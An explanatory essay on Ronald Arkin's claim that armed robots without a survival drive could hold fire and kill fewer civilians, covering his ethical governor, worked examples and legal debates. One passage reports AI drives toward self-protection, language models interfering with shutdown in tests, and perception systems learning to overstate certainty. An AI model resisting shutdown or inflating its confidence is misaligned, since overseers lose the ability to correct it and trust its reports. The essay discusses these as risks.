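# Ronald Arkin's argument that robots without self-preservation need not "shoot first"

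## What Arkin argued and why self-preservation matters

Soldiers at a military checkpoint may have only a few seconds to decide whether a car speeding towards them carries a bomb or a family. They risk being killed if they hold their fire and killing civilians if they shoot. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that an armed robot in their place could take the risk of waiting, because it has no life to lose, and that such robots might eventually kill fewer civilians by mistake than soldiers do. Some scholars of the law of armed conflict (the treaties and customs that govern how wars are fought) and the United States government have made similar arguments.

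Arkin developed the argument in a three-year project funded by the US Army Research Office. In the final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), he said the aim was robots that "can perhaps act more humanely than humans do under highly stressful conditions". The project also produced a technical report in 2007 and a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, in 2009. In 2010 he published a shorter statement of the argument, drawn mainly from the book, as *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* in the *Journal of Military Ethics*.

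The Army also funded an online opinion survey, whose respondents did not share Arkin's optimism. Arkin reported that 56% of them opposed letting an autonomous robot take human life, in both open warfare and covert operations. They saw saving soldiers' lives as the clearest benefit of military robots and the risk to civilians as the main worry, which is nearly the reverse of Arkin's thesis. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the survey does not represent the general public, but it shows that the thesis was not obvious even to people well disposed to robots.

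An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Arkin defines it in much the same way, and he does not use "autonomy" to mean free will. With a remotely operated weapon, such as the Predator drone, a person at a distance chooses the targets and fires on them. The term "uncrewed system" covers both. Under the law of armed conflict, the duty of distinction requires attacking only combatants and military objects, never civilians as such. The law also requires precautions in attack, which are feasible steps to verify targets and limit civilian harm. The lawyer Marco Sassòli later based a legal version of Arkin's point on this duty to take precautions.

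### The steps of the argument

Arkin presents the idea in a few sentences. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

1. Soldiers sometimes fire on people they have not identified, partly because waiting could cost them their own lives.
2. A robot need not value its own survival.
3. A robot can therefore hold its fire, and accept being hit, while it checks what it is aiming at.
4. So robots will kill fewer civilians by mistake than soldiers would in the same position.

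The claim about soldiers is empirical and could be false, or true only in some situations. The claim about robots is mostly a matter of design, since engineers decide what a machine protects. For waiting to reduce civilian deaths, the extra seconds also have to bring in information that settles what the target is, and the robot has to be able to interpret it. A robot that still cannot tell a family from a bomber after ten seconds has gained nothing by waiting, unless its orders are to let doubtful cars through. Arkin accepts this, and in 2010 he listed perception good enough to tell combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" still unsolved.

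Self-preservation may also be hard for engineers to leave out. At the 2008 conference in Memphis where Arkin presented part of his design, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems would develop a drive towards self-protection unless designers took care to prevent it. Omohundro had in mind powerful systems that learn and improve themselves, whereas Arkin proposed a robot under fixed prohibitions, with a software component, the ethical governor, that blocks unlawful attacks. But a similar problem can arise even in a simple machine. A robot destroyed by a bomb can no longer guard a gate, so optimising a robot for success at guarding also favours behaviour that keeps it intact. Arkin's wording leaves room for this, since he says only that self-preservation need not be "a foremost drive, if at all". Designers therefore have to build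 in indifference to being hit and test for it.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much depends on the value of the shooter's survival. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not Arkin's own. Let *p* be the chance that the approaching car is hostile, *L* the loss if it attacks, and *C* the cost of killing a civilian. Assume that firing at once always stops an attack. Firing then costs *C* whenever the car turns out to be harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Holding fire costs *L* whenever the car turns out to be hostile, an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Firing is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*) × *C* is less than *p* × *L*, which rearranges to:

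*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *C* is 1, soldiers who put the loss of their own lives at 4 will fire once the probability of an attack exceeds 0.2. If a robot takes their place and its owners put its destruction at 0.05, the threshold rises to about 0.95.

Suppose a hundred cars approach in this way, each with a 30% chance of being hostile. The soldiers fire on all of them and hit about 70 harmless cars. By their own weights this is a loss of 70, while holding fire would have meant a loss of 120, because about 30 attackers would have reached them. The robot never fires and is attacked about 30 times, for a loss of 1.5. The soldiers are not angry, careless or panicked, and they estimate the danger exactly as well as the robot does. They still shoot far more civilians because, unlike the robot, they have to weigh the risk to their own lives.

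The robot's advantage is limited to doubtful cases, because the soldiers and the robot both hold fire when *p* is below 0.2 and both shoot when it is above 0.95. *L* must also include everyone the attack would harm. If soldiers are asleep behind the gate or civilians are queuing at it, putting a robot in front still leaves much of the loss. At *L* = 2, the robot's threshold for shooting falls to one third.

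Who sets *C* also matters. An army that valued a foreign civilian's life at 0.01 and a robot at 0.05 would get a threshold of about 0.17, lower than that of the soldiers who fear for their lives. A robot sentry makes it easier for an army to spare civilians, but the army still has to want to spare them and write the robot's orders accordingly.

The formula treats the choice as a single decision, so it understates the value of waiting. In practice, *p* changes as the car approaches, for example if the driver brakes or a child becomes visible in the back seat. A shooter who can accept being hit can collect that evidence and decide later. The value of waiting depends on how quickly the evidence comes in, which the example doesn't specify.

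### Five other reasons

Arkin gives six reasons for expecting robots to behave better than soldiers, and the first is that robots need not protect themselves. The other five are separate arguments, and someone could reject all of them and still accept the one above.

Three of them concern knowledge. Robots may carry better sensors, such as radar that works through walls. They may combine information from more sources, and faster, than a person can. They also need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into a story they already believe. Arkin cites the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case where this tendency is thought to have played a part. In the example, all three advantages would improve the estimate of *p*. They would help equally however much the shooter had to lose, and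 soldiers could have them too, through better equipment or software that advises them.

Another reason is that designers can build robots without emotions that cloud judgement. This overlaps with the point about self-preservation, because fear is one of the emotions Arkin has in mind. But panic makes a soldier misjudge the danger, whereas self-preservation may lead even a calm soldier who judges it correctly to shoot. Anger instead makes a soldier care less about the person in the car, which lowers *C*.

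Arkin's last reason is that a robot working alongside soldiers could record and report violations by anyone on the battlefield, and its presence alone might make the soldiers behave better.

### How the wording changed

Arkin's argument did not originally include the phrase most closely tied to it, that a robot has no need to "shoot first". Lemonodor's blog post *Ethics in Lethal Robots* (February 2008) reproduces the six reasons as they stood in the 2007 technical report. In the first, Arkin already argued that robots do not need to protect themselves when they are unsure of a target, and that a commander can sacrifice them if necessary. By 2010 he had added the sentence "There is no need for a 'shoot first, ask-questions later' approach."

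Arkin made the strongest form of the claim in an essay from about 2013, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He repeated that robots need not "shoot first" and proposed a "first-do-no-harm" strategy instead. He added that robots can "truly assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant", which soldiers learn to do in training but some find hard in practice. In the earlier versions the robot merely lacks a motive for firing early, while in this one it takes on a danger that would otherwise fall on civilians, as the robot in the example does when it absorbs 30 attacks so that 70 harmless cars can pass.

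Four years later, the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA 2017) published a chapter by Arkin in a volume on autonomous weapons. The chapter lists the six reasons but omits the slogan, with neither "shoot first" nor "first-do-no-harm" appearing in them. Arkin did not explain the omission, and he may have been shortening the text, since he also trimmed several of the other reasons. The statement that robots need not protect themselves when a target is uncertain stayed almost word for word the same from 2007 to 2017, so an objection to the slogan alone would miss most of what he was defending.

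### The evidence about soldiers

Arkin's main evidence that soldiers fall short is a survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq that the US Army Surgeon General's Office reported in November 2006. He reproduces twelve of its findings. About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant needlessly hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% of the troops thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would have allowed torture in some circumstances. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

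Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, and violations also rose among those who had lost a member of their team. These findings give good support to Arkin's point about emotions, but much less to his point about self-preservation. None of the twelve findings counts shootings of people whom a soldier had failed to identify or measures fear for one's own life. The closest are that just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement (a military's own orders on when its forces may use force) to accomplish the mission, and that 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. Checkpoint shootings might be among these cases, but the findings don't establish that.

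The rest of Arkin's article also has little direct evidence for the first premise, which needs evidence about people who must decide under threat. Arkin gathers eleven explanations for why troops commit war crimes, including revenge for heavy losses, weak leadership, unclear orders, frustration and pleasure in killing, but not fear of being killed. He also cites S. L. A. Marshall's 1947 claim that only 15% of the American infantrymen he studied had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. According to Marshall, the accuracy of the enemy's fire made no observable difference. If he was right, mortal danger did not make most of those men quick to shoot. This does not refute the first premise, because a firefight differs from a checkpoint, where shooting may be the only way to stop the threat.

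### What Arkin did not claim

Arkin presented the thesis as a forecast. In a 2008 *New York Times* quotation reprinted by his book's publisher, he called it a "research hypothesis" that robots could behave more ethically in battle than people currently do. He did not expect them to be perfect. His standard was fewer violations than human soldiers commit in similar circumstances, so a robot could meet it and still kill civilians by mistake. In 2010 he was "convinced" that robots could reach that standard but thought it "too early to tell" whether his own project would succeed. These statements are compatible, but only the second is about an actual system.

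Arkin's essay of about 2013 calls for a "restricted, careful and graded introduction" of such weapons, with robots working alongside soldiers in narrow situations. He described his prototype, which he had tested only in simulation, as "baby-steps", and said better-than-human conduct would come "not soon and not easily". He thought calls for an outright ban were premature but supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. In his 2017 chapter for UNODA, he judged that ethical software of this kind was "likely a decade or two away" from use in battle.

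Arkin expected the first suitable uses to come in wars between states, not in the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time, where fighters hide among civilians. Checkpoints like those described above are typical of those campaigns, so he did not propose near-term use of his robots in the setting where the harm from shooting first is easiest to see.

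## Holding fire in Arkin's robot design, and what the simulations tested

Arkin's team at Georgia Tech turned the idea into a software design and published it in 2009 with a prototype that ran in simulation. The robot's ordinary control software proposes each action, and a component called the ethical governor checks every proposal to use lethal force before it reaches the weapons. The governor can allow the action, change how the robot carries it out, or block it. It is named after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe limits.

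### From a sighting to a shot

Whether the robot holds its fire depends on the first check. For each possible target, the perception system supplies a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a number, λ, for how certain the classification is. The robot may not fire if λ is below a threshold, τ, which an army sets before the mission. In the checkpoint example, τ would be the probability above which the robot shoots. Because τ is fixed in advance, it can't drop while a car is speeding towards the gate, as a frightened soldier's threshold might.

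The design is much vaguer about what the robot should do while it waits. Arkin's team wrote that the system "could invoke" tactics to make the identification more certain, but specified none. Their published algorithm has no branch for an uncertain target, so the program reports its status and repeats the same loop.

Once λ reaches τ, the governor makes three more checks in a fixed order:

1. **Prohibitions.** The governor compares the proposed attack with stored rules from the law of armed conflict and the mission's rules of engagement. One rule, for example, forbids attacking an identified target close to a cultural landmark. A single match blocks the attack.
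2. **Orders.** At least one active rule must oblige the robot to fire, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the robot leaves even a lawful target alone and continues its mission.
3. **Weapon and release point.** The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and looks for the release point that would do the least harm to people and buildings. It tries a less effective weapon only if every release point breaks a prohibition, or if the harm is too great for the target's military importance. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire.

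When the governor blocks an attack, it also reports which rule was responsible to the robot's planning software, so that the robot or a human commander can choose another course.

### Two simulated attacks

The team described two test scenarios in detail. In both, a simulated drone flew a set route looking for enemy soldiers, convoys and tanks, which it was allowed to attack only inside two marked zones. It carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. The team set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop. They rated the targets' military importance at 2 out of 5, which allowed only low collateral damage.

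In the first scenario, the drone found a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The control software proposed an attack, but the governor treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark, applied the prohibition and blocked the attack.

In the second scenario, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. No prohibition ruled out an attack altogether, and the drone's orders obliged it to engage convoys. The governor rejected release points from which a bomb would have damaged the hospital or the apartment building. It then found one from which a bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

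The taxi's occupants might have been safer if the drone had used a Hellfire missile. In the team's invented figures, a Hellfire could harm noncombatants within 20 feet and a bomb within 2,000 feet. But the missile had only a 20% chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb. The search stops at the first weapon that passes, so if the bomb is acceptable, the system never considers the missile.

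Both scenarios begin after the drone has confidently identified the enemy, with λ already above τ, so it never holds fire out of uncertainty. Since nobody attacks it, it also never has to risk being hit while it checks. The simulations show that a program can apply rules to facts it has been given and overrule control software that proposes to shoot every time, but they provide no evidence that a robot willing to wait would kill fewer civilians by mistake.

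Arkin's team called accurate target identification, with a measure of its uncertainty, "a major assumption" of the research, and they had not yet chosen a method for weighing evidence about a target. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who answered Arkin in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2010, doubted that robots could tell civilians from combatants well enough to choose targets.

A high firing threshold τ also gives little protection if the certainty estimate λ is wrong. Suppose a perception system reports a certainty of 0.95 for cars that turn out to be hostile only 70% of the time. If τ were 0.95, 30 of every 100 cars the robot fired on would be harmless, even though it followed its orders exactly.

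### An attempt to build the missing step

In 2018 the US military's research agency, DARPA, began looking for machines that could do some of this checking, under a programme called Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA). According to DARPA's *URSA* page, the programme aimed to detect and identify hostile forces before American troops came into contact with them, while people kept the final decision on how to respond. In *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (2020), Owen Daniels and Brian Williams, who worked on the programme's legal and ethical analysis, stressed that it was "not a weapons system".

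The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, explained it with almost the same example as the one above. In the Nextgov/FCW interview *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019), he described a van approaching a checkpoint at 55 miles an hour. Soldiers have 15 seconds to work out whether it is full of explosives or children, during which it travels about 370 metres. Both kinds of van look the same from outside, so soldiers put up a stop sign, then perhaps send up a flare, and learn from how the driver responds. In Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019), Root said he wanted to "replicate a traffic control point, but do so in the wild".

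DARPA's example, in Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018), follows a person walking towards a military installation. A drone warns the person by loudspeaker, and they run into a building and leave by another door. A second drone sets off a nonlethal flash-bang at a safe distance and gives a sterner warning. A third flies in front of the person and shines a harmless laser dot on them. If they keep walking, the system sends a human supervisor a summary of what it did and how the person responded.

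This kind of probing could make waiting worthwhile. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 approaching cars are hostile, and that hostile drivers ignore a signal 80% of the time and harmless ones 20% of the time. The probability that a car is hostile rises from 0.30 to about 0.63 after one ignored signal, 0.87 after a second and 0.96 after a third, just above the cheap robot's threshold of 0.95. If the robot fires only on cars that ignore all three signals, it hits about 15 attackers and, on average, fewer than one harmless car, whereas the soldiers in the earlier example hit about 70 harmless cars. The other 15 or so attackers reach the robot.

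That result assumes that the driver's responses to the three signals are independent. A driver who is deaf or whose brakes have failed will ignore all three for the same reason. If five of the harmless drivers are like this, the robot fires on them too, while still calculating that each is 96% likely to be hostile. Root recognised the problem, telling Nextgov/FCW that people might stay outside because they had not heard the warning, and that the system would then have to try another method, such as a laser on the ground.

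Other responses may mislead in the opposite direction. Root said that innocent suspects are often the angry ones under interrogation, and that someone having a bad day might throw a rock at a drone that got in their face. He worried that the drones could end up "terrorizing the population". There was also little data on how people react to them, and he was "not convinced that it's going to work". Daniels and Williams pointed to a lack of research on how reliably AI recognises certain kinds of human behaviour. They argued that a system unsure of someone's status would need to check with a human operator before doing anything that might cause that person disproportionate harm. Designers therefore had to leave time for the operator's review, though there may not be much when a van is 15 seconds away.

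DARPA awarded $22.6 million in contracts for an 18-month first phase, and Root expected about two teams to continue. Only one did, according to Kitware, a software company on that team, which planned field tests until the spring of 2022. *Integrating ELSI* (2024), a DARPA podcast episode on ethics in its programmes, described URSA in the past tense that May. Neither that description nor the programme page reports how often the system mistook harmless people for threats. URSA therefore shows how a machine might use the time it gains by waiting, without establishing that the method works.

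In Arkin's proposal, the same robot takes the risk of approaching an unknown person and has the authority to shoot them. A machine can take that risk without that authority. If most of the benefit comes from sending something expendable to look, an unarmed drone could provide much of it.

### Whether the robot would really be expendable

Even with perfect perception, a robot waits only if people set τ high enough, and Arkin's design doesn't require them to. Changing the stored rules that come from the law of armed conflict requires "two-key" permission, but Arkin describes no such requirement for τ, which can change from mission to mission.

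In 2009 Arkin argued that a robot should value civilian lives above its own existence, because it has no need to plead self-defence, as soldiers often do after killing civilians. He conceded that there was no guarantee anyone would build robots this way, but he held that an ethical design required it.

An army may have reasons to value its robots more highly. It might own only a few, or fear that the enemy will capture one and copy it. In the earlier formula, the cheap robot had a loss *L* of 0.05 and a firing threshold of about 0.95. If its owners instead value the robot as highly as a civilian's life, *L* is 1 and the threshold falls to 0.5. This robot still holds fire when 30% of cars are hostile, but it shoots in many doubtful cases where the cheap one would wait. To make it fire at 30%, its owners would have to value it at more than about 2.3 civilian lives. The robot's value alone can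 therefore weaken Arkin's argument, but in this example it would have to be extreme to make the robot fire as readily as the soldiers.

The need to protect other people can make the robot fire much more easily. Suppose the bomb would kill four soldiers behind the robot, and the army values each of them as much as a civilian. *L* is then 4 and the threshold is 0.2. Although the robot has no fear and no life to lose, it fires on all 100 cars, just as the soldiers did, including about 70 that are harmless.

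The army could avoid much of this by stationing the robot far enough ahead that an explosion there would harm nobody else. Barriers could stop a car from reaching the soldiers. The robot's restraint would then depend as much on the checkpoint's layout as on its software. That separation may be impossible where a robot patrols beside troops or guards a crowd that cannot move back.

### Enemies who know that the robot waits

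An enemy who learns that a robot holds its fire can exploit this. Attackers might drive slowly, obey the first few signals or carry civilians in the car. If hostile drivers learn to ignore signals only as often as harmless drivers do, their responses don't help the robot tell them apart, and the probability of an attack stays at 0.30 however many signals it sends. Attackers may also come more often once they know they can get close.

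How much this matters depends again on what the attack destroys. With 70 harmless cars among those approaching, firing on every car kills 70 civilians, a loss of 70 in the example's units. If each attack destroys a robot worth 0.05, holding fire leads to the same loss after 1,400 attacks. If the robot is worth 1, it takes 70 attacks, and if each attack also kills four soldiers behind the robot, it takes fewer than 18. An army can therefore tolerate attackers exploiting the restraint of a low-value robot that stands alone, at least until it runs out of replacements.

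The calculation leaves out the civilians whom attackers might bring along as cover. If attackers know that a robot holds fire when it is unsure about a car, this tactic becomes more useful, which could endanger people who would otherwise have stayed away. Soldiers under strict rules of engagement face the same problem, so this is partly an objection to restraint in general.

### Survival as a means to an end

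Omohundro's warning about self-protection still applies even if the army regards the robot as expendable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Researchers have since found that some language models interfere in tests with attempts to shut them down.

Arkin's governor offers some protection because its prohibitions do not depend on mission success. Even a robot that acted to preserve itself could not fire on a car while λ was below τ. The protection would weaken if engineers also trained the perception system on mission success, since a system rewarded for stopping attacks could learn to overstate its certainty.

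The governor also checks only lethal actions. Control software that had learned to protect the robot could pass every check and still keep the robot too far from a suspicious car to see a child in the back seat. Tests for this tendency would have to record where the robot goes as well as when it shoots.

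## How the law on verifying targets treats a machine that can wait

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, anyone who plans an attack or orders one must do "everything feasible" to check that the target is military and not civilian. The United States has not joined the treaty, but the duty is also part of customary law, which binds every state. Aurel Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the duty isn't only for generals. The British military manual extends it to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, which would include soldiers at a checkpoint.

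The word "feasible" was a compromise. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, had drafted a version requiring attackers to ensure that their targets were military. The British delegation objected that this absolute obligation was unrealistic, and the conference settled for requiring what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Under most readings, those circumstances include danger to the attacker's own forces. Under New Zealand's manual, for example, commanders should consider the risk their troops would run in gathering more information. On these readings, soldiers do not have to approach a suspicious car if doing so would probably kill them.

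Danger also affects how sure an attacker must be. Under the treaty, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but states disagree about how much doubt is enough. Norway allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty", while the United Kingdom presumes civilian status only where the doubt is substantial. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, ask whether a reasonable attacker would hesitate, and they let that attacker consider the protection of his own forces.

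By these standards, the earlier checkpoint example looks too favourable to the robot, because the soldiers fired on cars with a 30% chance of being hostile, which Norway's test forbids. Suppose instead that law-abiding soldiers fire only above 50%, and that 100 cars approach, each with a 60% chance of being hostile. The soldiers fire on all of them and hit about 40 harmless cars. The cheap robot, with its 95% threshold, spares those 40 and is attacked about 60 times. The robot still does better than these soldiers, but only when the probability is between 50% and 95%. Below 50%, it does better only than soldiers who break the law.

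### From less risk to more checking

In law, Arkin's argument depends on the word "feasible". An attacker must carry out every feasible check on a target, and danger to troops can make a check infeasible. If a robot takes the troops' place, that danger disappears and more checks become feasible. The same rule may then require more checks from an army that sends a robot than from one that sends soldiers.

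Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that uncrewed systems "are not constrained by the notion of self-preservation", so an army could program them to hold fire until someone fires at them, or sacrifice them to reveal a combatant. Either tactic could greatly reduce doubt about a target. Schmitt and Thurnher took the idea from Arkin's book, so their article applies his claim to the law but adds no new evidence for it.

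The first tactic works better against gunmen than against suicide bombers. A gunman who shoots at the robot has shown that he is taking part in the fighting, so the robot, or another one nearby, can lawfully shoot back. A suicide bomber reveals himself only by blowing up the car, which leaves nobody to shoot. Waiting still spares the harmless drivers, but it doesn't help the army hit the right car.

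It is less clear that the law would require more of the robot. Schmitt and Thurnher include the survival of the weapon system itself among the military considerations that bear on feasibility. In their example, an army could send a drone to take a closer look at a target area. If better identification would not justify the risk to the drone, perhaps because the army needs it elsewhere, sending it is not feasible and the law does not require it. An army with only a few robots could make the same case for keeping them back from suspicious cars. The loss of a machine should weigh much less than the loss of a soldier, but the law sets no fixed measure for weighing the loss of robots against harm to civilians.

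They also wrote that "more may not be asked of autonomous weapon systems than of human-operated systems", in reply to people who wanted to ban such weapons because an enemy could deceive them, as enemies have deceived soldiers for centuries. Taken out of that context, the remark seems to rule out the stricter duty. But robots and soldiers can be held to the same standard of reasonableness and still be expected to act differently, because a reasonable attacker in no danger can do more to verify a target.

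Much therefore depends on how a court would imagine that reasonable attacker. For doubtful targets, Schmitt and Thurnher proposed asking whether a reasonable human with all the robot's information would attack, but they did not say where that human would be. If he is at the barrier with a car coming at him, the robot may shoot when a frightened soldier could. If he is watching a screen far away, neither he nor the robot can justify shooting by the danger to himself. Arkin's argument depends on the second reading. Schmitt and Thurnher also suggested that a system could accept more doubt about vehicles moving towards friendly forces than about those moving away, which makes sense if there are soldiers behind the robot but not if it is alone.

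Article 57 also requires attackers to choose, as far as feasible, the weapons and tactics that do least harm to civilians. On Schmitt and Thurnher's reading, an army may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would harm fewer civilians, would be just as likely to succeed and would not put its operator at significant risk. If the operator would be at significant risk, this prohibition does not apply, and the army could lawfully send a robot that kills more civilians than soldiers would, as long as the expected harm was not excessive compared with the military gain. So danger to soldiers, which is a reason to send a robot that can wait before firing, could also justify sending one that is worse at sparing civilians.

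### Sassòli's version

Marco Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, made the same point more hopefully. He had seen many violations by people in real wars, and he first felt that autonomous weapons might respect the law better. People often kill to avoid being killed, he wrote, but a robot has no survival instinct. It can delay force "until the last, most appropriate moment", when it has established that the target and the attack are lawful.

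That sentence assumes the evidence arrives in time. A car may reach the gate before the robot has identified who is inside, and lacking a survival instinct does not help the robot identify them any sooner.

Under Sassòli's conditions, the machine must be able to perceive the information that the law makes relevant and apply the law to it, and people must be able to ensure that it does nothing its creators did not want. He thought that targeting decisions involve no subjective value judgements that a machine could not make, which many other lawyers dispute, particularly for the rule against excessive civilian harm. He also wanted agreement on who is responsible for a machine's mistakes, how to compare its performance with that of people, and how to keep its information about the military value of its targets up to date.

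Finally, he asked states to redefine which precautions count as feasible in attacks with such systems. The drone example shows why this is needed. A new definition would have to settle whether an army may count the price of a robot as a reason not to check a target, and whether feasibility depends on the robot's situation or on that of the people who sent it. Otherwise, an army could use robots to keep its soldiers safe while still checking targets only as carefully as it expected of soldiers in danger.

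### The American version

The United States brought the argument to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in April 2018, in its paper *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*. The paper lists five ways the technology might protect civilians, the last of which is reducing the need for immediate fire in self-defence. Troops under attack have to respond quickly, which leaves them less time for precautions. If machines take the exposed positions, the troops can keep their distance and use "tactical patience".

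The American examples are more modest than Arkin's robot. Remotely piloted aircraft and ground robots scout ahead of patrols that might meet an ambush or a roadside bomb. A radar traces mortar shells back to the weapon that fired them, and a set of microphones called Boomerang locates the source of gunfire in less than a second, so troops are less likely to shoot at the wrong building. A defensive gun called C-RAM shoots down incoming rockets and shells, which gives commanders more time to consider their response.

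In each case people get more time or better information, and they still decide whether to shoot at other people. Only C-RAM attacks anything by itself, and its targets are projectiles. The examples therefore support the first half of Arkin's case, that someone who is less exposed can wait longer, but they are not evidence about whether a machine should then choose whom to kill. The United States gave no figures for civilian deaths before and after troops began using any of this equipment.

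### Whether a person has to decide

The most direct legal objection is that people must verify targets. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 and since updated, argues that the people who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and cannot delegate this to a machine. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly whom it will strike, or when and where, so they would have to judge in advance every strike it might make across the area and time in which it is active.

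For a robot at a checkpoint, this would mean judging, before anyone has seen a car, whether the robot may shoot at it. The evidence that makes waiting worthwhile arrives only after the robot is activated. In the ICRC's view, a machine's response to that evidence cannot replace a person's judgement, however long the machine can wait.

Sari replies that this misunderstands the duty. Article 57 requires an attacker to verify the particular person or object under attack, not just that the weapon's targets are of a lawful type. When a weapon picks its own targets, there is no particular target to verify at activation, so the duty continues until the weapon has found one. If only people could verify targets, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and neither the ICRC nor most states take that position. In his view, the law specifies what an attacker must achieve but leaves open whether a person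 or a machine verifies the target.

He adds that a machine does what the law requires in cases of doubt if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level, because it does not treat the target as military. This closely fits Arkin's design. Whether the level is high enough is a question about the quality of the system.

A machine that waits for confirmation already exists. As Sari describes it, the Israeli Harpy is a flying munition that circles over a chosen area, detects radar signals and compares them with a stored list of enemy air-defence radars. When it finds a match, it dives on the radar, destroying both. If the radar switches off before impact, the Harpy abandons the attack. The Harpy has no life to protect and can search for more than two hours, but its targets are easy to identify because the signal it looks for is what marks the radar as a target. An approaching car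 gives off no comparable signal that a sensor could use to identify the driver as hostile.

Sari argues that if people can verify a target with more confidence than a machine can, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. An army may leave the whole task to a capable machine only when involving people would do too much harm to the operation, for example by slowing the attack until it was pointless. This creates a difficulty for Arkin, because a robot that can risk being hit has much less reason to hurry. The longer it can wait, the harder it is for the army to claim that it could not have asked a person in time. That claim would still be plausible if the enemy had jammed the robot's communications, or if one operator were watching more robots than he could follow. Otherwise, the law may favour a robot that waits and calls a human operator before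 it shoots.

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller gave a broader answer in 2023. He argued that the critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons well under fire, whereas psychological research shows that danger and bias distort human decisions. This is a good reply to the claim that people will always make better choices, but it has less force against the ICRC, which is also concerned with who remains accountable for the choice.

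The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and limit the rest to places without civilians. Under those rules, Arkin's robot could not guard a road that civilians use, and on a road without civilians, its ability to wait would not save any. No such treaty is close. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Activists also blamed the United States, but this does not show that Washington still relies on its 2018 argument about self-defence, because a government can oppose a treaty for many reasons.

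### Recognising surrender

The law also forbids attacks on people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow doubted that machines could reliably recognise surrender, which depends on what a person intends and can take many forms. But a robot without fear has a clear advantage when a man walks towards it with his hands up, because it can let him approach. Soldiers may shoot him because they suspect a hidden bomb.

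Schmitt and Thurnher accepted in 2013 that software for reading human intentions was in its infancy. But they argued that people already fire weapons without being able to read intentions, including air-to-air missiles with a range of more than 100 nautical miles, and that nobody seriously calls those missiles unlawful for that reason. The comparison is weaker for a robot at a gate. Sparrow thought the problem of recognising surrender was less serious when a target has little opportunity to surrender between launch and impact. A robot that waits gives people that opportunity, so it needs to recognise surrender more than a missile does.

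Raised hands or a white flag are easier to judge than a man who has dropped his rifle but keeps walking, or one too badly hurt to signal anything. If the robot cannot tell, it can keep holding its fire, provided nobody else is in danger.

### Killing or disabling

Unlike a soldier, a robot that shoots the wrong person cannot plead that it feared for its life. The law still does not require robots to disable people instead of killing them, because permission to attack enemy fighters does not depend on self-defence. An army may attack them even when they pose no immediate danger, unless they have surrendered or can no longer fight.

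Lawyers disagree about whether soldiers must capture an enemy rather than kill him when capture would be easy. Schmitt and Thurnher describe the dispute, which began with the ICRC's 2009 guidance. Critics answered that a fighter who wants to live can surrender, and that the law requires nothing more of the attacker. On their view, a robot may kill wherever a soldier may. If the ICRC is right, however, robots would make the duty to capture much wider, because the danger to the captors is often what makes capture impractical.

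The case for disabling is stronger when the robot does not know whether the person is an enemy. Schmitt and Thurnher note that an autonomous system might carry non-lethal weapons that crewed systems lack. Attackers must choose feasible means that reduce harm to civilians, so an army with an effective non-lethal weapon might have to use it at a checkpoint, where some drivers are harmless.

Suppose that a weapon stops a car without killing the driver, and that using it on a harmless car counts as a loss of 0.1 instead of 1 in the earlier formula. In the earlier case with four soldiers behind the robot, *L* was 4 and the robot killed the people in about 70 harmless cars. With the disabling weapon, the robot's threshold for firing falls from 0.2 to about 0.02. It still fires on every car, but the loss from the 70 mistakes drops from 70 to 7.

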